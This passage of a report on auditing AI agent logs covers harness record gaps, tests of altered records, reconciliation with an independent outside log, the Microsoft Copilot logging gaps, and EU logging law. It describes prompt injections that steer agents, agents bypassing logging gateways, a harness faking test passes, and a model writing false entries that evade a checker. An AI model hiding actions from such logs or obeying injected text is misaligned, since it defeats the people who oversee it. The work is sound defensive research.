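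Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its record was missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

The rejected calls never ran, so this gap doesn't hide a change to another system, but it could hide important evidence. If the support agent's model had proposed three emails at once, one of them to a stranger, a harness like this would have recorded only the email the model proposed next. An investigator would have no sign that the model, perhaps because of a prompt injection, had tried to email the stranger.

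Such gaps came mostly from one harness. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But a company can't tell from its own log whether its harness is unreliable.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why this makes it harder for a company to prove that its agents followed a rule than for someone else to prove that they broke it. Suppose a company claims that its agents sent no unapproved emails to outside addresses in March. One authentic record of such an email, together with a complete list of approvals, would disprove the claim, but a signed log with no such email would not prove it, because the log would look the same if the harness had sent one without recording it. To prove the claim, the company needs an independent record in which any such email would have appeared.

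### Whether a careful reader can spot the problem

Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records and their 115 originals to three language models, one at a time. Each alteration removed, changed or invented one item. Groups of three people also read each record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
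| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it flagged only about half of the altered ones. Gemini flagged more of them, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. If 10 of a company's 1,000 records were altered, Sonnet would flag about five of those and about 50 of the others, so only one in 11 flagged records would actually be altered.

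The alterations were deliberately subtle, and readers would probably catch clumsier ones more often. Omissions are harder to catch because a well-hidden one leaves nothing to notice. When Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet directly whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, little better than guessing.

Sonnet flagged all 14 of aider's invented paragraphs when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted all 14 as the agent's own report. A company that uses a model to summarise its logs should therefore not expect the summaries to warn it about false entries.

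### A second log outside the harness

A harness must communicate with the model and act on files or other systems, so another program can monitor it at both points. Dai and colleagues routed all traffic to the model through a proxy, which passed on and copied every request and reply. Other software logged each program that started, its exit code, and each file that changed. The harness had no control over this second log, which was append-only and hash-chained. The researchers also used a public service to timestamp the log's latest hash.

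A program then compared the two logs to find items the harness had left out, which appeared only in the second log, and items it had added falsely or changed, which appeared only in its own log.

The strongest test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules in advance. The program detected 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls.

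Setting up the comparison takes some work for each kind of log. In an earlier test on five formats, each format needed 15 to 26 lines of rules on top of about 230 lines of shared code. The program exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had chosen beforehand. Most of these alarms had the same harmless cause, and further exemptions reduced the total to one false alarm. The second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though Dai and colleagues calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

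Dai and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the rules by giving them to a model and asking it to add false statements that the program would miss. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence had occurred at all. Allowing each sentence to count only once stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but the stricter program wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one agent.

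In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test's output to a pass before sending it to the model, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The operating system's log still contained the failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

Some changes still can't be detected. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the second log has only a code for success or failure, not the result's text. The company that runs the second log could also falsify it. If the model's provider keeps its own copies of the model calls, these can be checked against the second log. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched it exactly.

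The tasks were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The results are good evidence that an outside log can expose a false record, but a company whose agents send emails and make payments would need to measure its own detection and false-alarm rates.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot gap

In 2025, the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot had a gap, and customers were already relying on it. The log is supposed to list the files Copilot used. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product feature that depended on the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had read the file. He found he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee could therefore have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual record in the log.

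Korman reported the fault to Microsoft and described what followed in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft began trying to reproduce the fault on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him a full fix would follow on 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important". It declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, because it reserved CVEs for "critical" faults of this kind. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

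The fault was probably much older. Heise's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had pointed it out at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Accounts differ on how much was missing. Pistachio calls the audit log "empty", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also refers to access without a log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* says there was an entry but it lacked the file's name. Heise also describes an empty entry, so this narrower version seems more likely. If so, an investigator could still see who had used Copilot and when, but not what they had read.

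Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the request after the fix and found the files listed in the audit record. This independent test supports the claim that Microsoft fixed the fault. The main evidence that Microsoft chose not to notify customers is Korman's account of the call.

A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were incomplete from the start. If customers weren't told, they had no reason to doubt their old records. A customer who knows about the fault can search for Copilot entries from before 18 August 2025 that list no files. Some of those requests will have used no file, so the customer should treat the missing file names as unknown and look for other evidence, such as the text of the prompt.

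Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, left no record of four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's documentation said it logged: changing an agent's sign-in settings, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. An attacker with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the agent and extracted its data from outside, with no record of any of these steps.

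Microsoft fixed the logging of all four actions by October 2025, but two were missing again in November. In March 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported that the problem continued intermittently and that Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce it. A complete log may therefore start missing actions later.

### Where to write the logs

The best place for a second log depends on what the company needs to confirm.

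| Place | What the log can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the harness and the model | What the model received and proposed | Whether a tool ran |
| Gateway between the harness and its tools | Which calls the harness sent | Calls that take another route |
| Tool server, such as a mail server | Which calls arrived and what the server did | Attempts that the harness blocked |
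| Operating system | Which programs ran and which files changed | Why the agent acted, and usually what a message contained |

For Maria's request, the mail server could confirm the email to the address on file, but not the blocked attempt, which never reached the server. The company would need a log from the model gateway to show that the model had proposed the personal address.

The harness's log is still needed because it links the action to Maria's instruction and the guardrail checks, whereas the mail server may have recorded only the service account.

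A gateway's log is reliable only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee a complete log because an agent could bypass it. Dai and colleagues ran the harness on an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A company could do something similar by giving the tool's credentials only to the gateway, so that a direct call would fail.

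The two logs also need different administrators. If the same person can edit both, they can make a false entry match.

### Reconciling two logs

Reconciliation means matching two logs and explaining every difference. For the harness and the mail server, it could work as follows:

1. Choose a period that ended long enough ago for late records to have arrived.
2. Match the records by their shared tool call identifier, or by time and recipient if the server didn't store it.
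3. Compare the details that both logs contain, such as the recipient and a hash of the text.
4. List the records that appear in only one log, checking in both directions.
5. Remove the differences that written rules already explain, and investigate the rest.

The kind of difference suggests where to look.

| Harness's log | Mail server's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Nothing | The email never arrived, the server lost its record, or the harness's entry is false |
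| Nothing | Sent | The harness failed to record the call, or someone used the account without the harness |
| Blocked | Sent | The harness didn't enforce the block, or the agent found another route |
| Sent to one address | Sent to a different address | Someone changed a record, or software between the two changed the address |
| Blocked | Nothing | The logs agree that no email went out |

When one log says "blocked" and the other says "sent", the company should respond fastest, because a forbidden action may have taken place. With 18,000 tool calls a day, even a 0.1% rate of harmless mismatches would produce 18 differences to explain each day. The rules for filtering out harmless mismatches should depend on the type of record, as they did in Dai and colleagues' tests. If a rule excused any record containing certain words, an attacker could easily hide by using those words.

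A company that has no second log can test its log with known actions. Datadog Security Labs found the Copilot Studio gap by performing actions that Microsoft documented as logged, waiting 24 hours and searching for the records. The test needs many actions if records go missing only sometimes. If a log randomly loses 1% of its records, 100 test actions have a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and 300 have a 95% chance.

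The company should repeat the test after every software update and at the busiest time of day. A harness that records every action at midnight may lose some at 14:02, when Maria and many of her colleagues are using their agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points out that whether a log stays complete under real load is a separate question from whether anyone can alter it.

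## What to store, for how long, and who may read it

A complete log of Maria Ortiz's request would contain the customer's record, both drafts of the email and the bank account number that the personal-data check removed from the first draft. These details would help an investigator, but they would also be useful to a thief. The log might even be a better target than the customer database, because the guardrails have already marked the sensitive passages.

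Some of the text is also a security risk. If an agent puts a password or API key in a tool call, anyone who finds it in the log can use it until someone cancels it. If the customer's notes contain a prompt injection, the log will contain it too, and any language model the company uses to summarise its logs will receive the attacker's instructions. That model should therefore have no tools for sending messages or changing records.

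### Metadata and content

A log can leave out the content of an event and keep only metadata, such as the time, type and outcome. Docker does this in its governance records, but they still have fields for the user's name and email address, the computer's name, and the file, website or tool that the agent tried to reach. When Docker checks an individual web request, it drops the query string, the part after the question mark that often contains search terms, but it records the path in the web address, so a path such as "/customers/lind/debts" would stay in the log.

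Companies choose which content Anthropic's Cowork exports by listing categories in the "otlpContentCapture" setting. One category covers users' prompts, another the model's responses, and a third the arguments of tool calls and the error messages of failed ones. None of the three covers what a successful tool call returned, such as the customer's record with the suspicious note. A company that wants this text would need to check whether another category or source supplies it.

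The setting is easy to get wrong. An empty list turns content off, but Cowork treats an empty string as if there were no setting. With no setting, current versions export only metadata, while some older versions export all three categories. Newer versions also export responses by default whenever they export prompts. Each employee's computer has its own copy of the setting, and a change takes effect only after the app restarts, so the log may contain one employee's prompts but not another's. The company should keep a dated record of each computer's setting, so that an investigator can tell whether a missing prompt was never captured or was lost later.

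Even with an empty list, the records still include the paths of folders a user has connected to a task. A folder name like "Disciplinary hearing, T. Novak" would reveal a lot. Anthropic advises companies to filter such names in the system that receives the records.

Microsoft's Copilot log records the identifiers of messages and files instead of their contents. The files stay behind their own access controls, and the log doesn't create another copy that could leak. However, an investigator who looks up a file months later may find that someone has edited or deleted it.

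GitLab stores no agent sessions in its audit report until someone turns storage on. This default protects privacy, but turning storage on after an incident does not recover earlier sessions. A company can partly make up for this by streaming the events to another system as they happen, which works even while storage is off. Some of GitLab's automated tasks, such as scanning code for flaws in its business logic, keep only metadata even when storage is on.

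### Redacted content

An investigator reading a redacted copy of Maria's first draft could see that it summarised an account and included a bank account number, without learning the number.

A redacting program can remove only what it detects. If the second draft passed evaluation 6 because the personal-data check missed a foreign account number, the same check would also leave that number in the log. A company should therefore use a different program to redact the log, or at least assume that redacted records still contain some personal data.

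Redaction can also remove evidence. If the program replaces every address with "[EMAIL]", a blocked email and a successful one appear to have the same recipient even when their addresses differ. Numbered labels such as "[EMAIL 1]" and "[EMAIL 2]" would show the difference without revealing either address, as long as the program uses the same label for the same address throughout the request.

### Guessing what a hash hides

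A company could store only a hash of each text and check it against any copy that turns up later. The copy has to match exactly, so even a footer added by the mail server would change the hash.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but an attacker can guess the input. A 10-digit phone number has 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible values. At a billion guesses a second, a computer can try them all in:

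10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

On average, it would find the number in half that time. A long, unpredictable text is much safer because there are too many possibilities to try.

Record 119, which describes the redaction in Maria's first draft, has a less obvious weakness, because its hash of the original text could reveal the redacted account number. The record also refers to the redacted version, and anyone who can read that version knows every word of the original except the number. If the number has eight digits, they can insert each of the 100 million possibilities and hash the result until it matches. Trying them all would take a tenth of a second at a billion guesses a second, or two seconds if the length of the text made each guess 20 times slower.

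### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash prevents this by combining the text with a secret key. The usual method is called HMAC:

t = HMAC(k, m)

Here m is the text, k is the key and t is the value that goes in the log. Someone who has t but not k can't test a guess at m. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try.

Anyone with the key can still find the phone number in about ten seconds, so the people who read the log shouldn't have the key. A separate service can hold it and check, for example, whether a given address is the one in record 118. The service also needs a limit on the number of checks, since an attacker could otherwise use it to test every phone number. At ten checks a second, trying all 10 billion numbers would take about 32 years.

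The same text and key always produce the same value, so an investigator can see that 40 requests used one address without knowing the address. This helps reveal patterns, but it also shows anyone reading the log which customers come up most often. A company can limit such matching by changing the key every month. If it destroys the old key, nobody can test guesses against that month's records, so the old data becomes less revealing without the company editing the log.

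When a user declines an agent's request to use certain tools, Docker's record includes an ordinary hash showing that the user answered the same request Docker had put on hold. Nobody has to read the request to check this.

### Questions each option leaves open

The table applies these options to Maria's request. Each row assumes that the company has no other copy of the content.

| What the log keeps | What an investigator can establish | What stays unanswerable |
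|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | The agent tried to send an email and a rule blocked it | Which address it tried, what the draft contained and what Maria had asked for |
| Prompts and responses, without tool details | Maria didn't supply the personal address | What the agent put in the blocked email |
| References to files and messages | Which customer record the agent read | What the record contained, if someone has changed it since |
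| Redacted content | The draft contained an account number | Whose number it was, and whether two addresses differed if they have the same label |
| Hashes, with or without a key | Whether a text that someone produces is the one the agent handled | What the text was, if nobody can produce it |
| Nothing, because storage was off | Nothing | Everything |

Metadata is enough to check a rule such as "no payment without approval", if the log includes every field the rule requires. It is a poor basis for investigating a suspected prompt injection, because the evidence is in the text. A company could keep metadata for every request and put content in a separate store with stricter access and a shorter deletion period. The log's hash chain can cover a keyed hash of each text, so deleting the text later doesn't break the chain.

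### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes in this category stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems built into certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but Maria's support agent, which emails account summaries, probably wouldn't be.

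The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
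- letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

Article 12 sets out specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. The article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or guardrails.

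This is the only place where Article 12 requires a log to identify anyone, and it covers only the people who check a match. In Maria's case, they would correspond to an approver, not to the initiator. A company may have good reasons to put the initiator's name in every record, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and high-risk systems work together. Its reason is that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't show. This is a good argument for recording how people used the system. It is less clear that the law requires it, because the three purposes are broad and nothing in the article deals specifically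 with these interactions.

Two other articles set the retention periods. Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page includes an exception where other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

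None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas says the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the same dates for the logging duty.

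### Choosing a retention period

Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, which is one to four days short of six calendar months. A company that must keep a high-risk system's logs for six months would need to export them before Microsoft deletes them.

The six-month minimum may also limit how soon a company can delete content. Article 26 refers to automatically generated logs and doesn't distinguish metadata from content. If a high-risk system logs prompts, its deployer probably can't delete them after 90 days unless data protection law requires earlier deletion. The company should decide whether it needs the prompts before logging them.

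For other systems, the company can base the retention period on how long problems take to be discovered. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. A company that deleted content after 30 days would no longer have had the content from that incident. At 18,000 tool calls a day, keeping content for 90 days instead of a year reduces what a thief could copy from 6.57 million calls to 1.62 million, or by about three-quarters.

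When a complaint arrives, the company should suspend deletion of the logs for the request in question and the rest of its session. Otherwise, the evidence could be deleted while investigators are still arranging access to it.

### The GDPR and monitoring at work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, however, requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes, not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. Maria's name and the customer's account number in the log are both personal data. If the company replaces her name with a keyed hash, the GDPR still applies to the record while the company holds the key and can work out who she is.

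Possible future use is a weak reason to keep every prompt. But CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging, says in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A company can therefore log more content during a short trial, check which fields investigators use, and then stop logging the rest.

Limiting the purposes for which logs may be used matters most for employees. Records of how quickly Maria answered approval prompts are useful to an investigator, but they also show how fast she works and when she takes breaks. A company that collected these times to investigate unauthorised actions shouldn't assume it may use them to rank its staff.

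The AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Where the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people before processing starts, the deployer must use the provider's information about the system to carry it out.

National rules can be stricter. The amended AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets countries keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and allows collective agreements to do the same. The GDPR also lets countries make more specific rules about employees' data. A log format that is lawful in one country may therefore need changes before the company uses it in another.

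### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard

Article 12 leaves most of the details open, so companies will look to technical standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, calls the international version "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. The international version may therefore already be published, but the name alone doesn't confirm it.

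*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the earlier draft, which calls for timestamps, error details and identifiers for the system's components, but for user identifiers only "where privacy permits". The draft also recommends long-term storage only for logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes. These provisions may have changed in the final draft.

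A second standard, *prEN 18229-1* from the European standards organisation CEN, builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and covers Article 12 directly. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The draft has been out for comment since May 2026, and CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. Companies would then have about six months to adopt it before the December deadline.

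The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing who gave an instruction or whether an approver read the proposed action.

The draft may ask for longer retention than the act's minimum. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, for example, the applicant might learn of the fault only a year later, when other applicants go to court. A log kept for six months would be gone by then. Nobody knows in advance how long it will take to identify and attribute a harm, so the company has to estimate this and be able to justify the estimate under the GDPR.

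### Who may read the log

The people who run an agent shouldn't control its audit log, but they need to read some of its records to fix the agent. The table gives a suggested starting point for dividing access.

| Reader | Routine access | Access that needs a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Metadata for every request | Prompts, drafts and tool results |
| Engineers who run the agent | Errors and timings, without users' names | The content of a request they are repairing |
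| Maria's manager | Totals for the team | Maria's individual requests |
| Outside auditor | Metadata for an agreed period | The content of particular requests |

Products don't always divide access this way. In GitLab, only users with the Owner role for the top-level group can view the list of agent sessions. Owners can also change the storage setting, so an owner who set up the agents could read the evidence about their own work or stop GitLab from storing it. Streaming the events to a system that someone else controls would reduce this risk.

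Giving records to a third party creates another copy to protect. According to VDE's summary, the ISO draft allows a third party access only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion when it no longer needs the records.

The system should also record who reads the log, when, why, what they search for and which entries they open. Searches matter because a manager who searches for Maria's blocked requests can learn how many there were without opening any. This second log can be short because it doesn't need to copy the content. If five officers each open 40 entries a day, it grows by 200 rows a day, plus their searches. A reviewer from another department could check a sample every week.

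### What the named user may see and contest

The GDPR gives Maria the right to ask for a copy of her personal data and to have inaccurate data corrected. The copy could include the requests recorded under her name, what she typed and the results of the guardrail checks. The company may need to remove the customer's details first, because Maria's right to a copy doesn't override other people's rights. The customer has the same rights, but their data is harder to find in a log full of free text than in one with only metadata.

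Letting Maria see her records routinely would be fairer than making her file a legal request after an accusation. She may notice an instruction she didn't give. If she finds a wrong headline, someone other than the agent's operators should review it.

Audit logs are awkward to correct because nobody should edit them. Suppose Maria says that a colleague used her unlocked computer at 14:02. The original record still correctly shows which account was signed in, even if someone else was typing. The GDPR lets people add a supplementary statement to incomplete data, which suits an append-only log. The company can add Maria's statement as a new record linked to request R-2071, and the log viewer can show it to anyone who opens the row.
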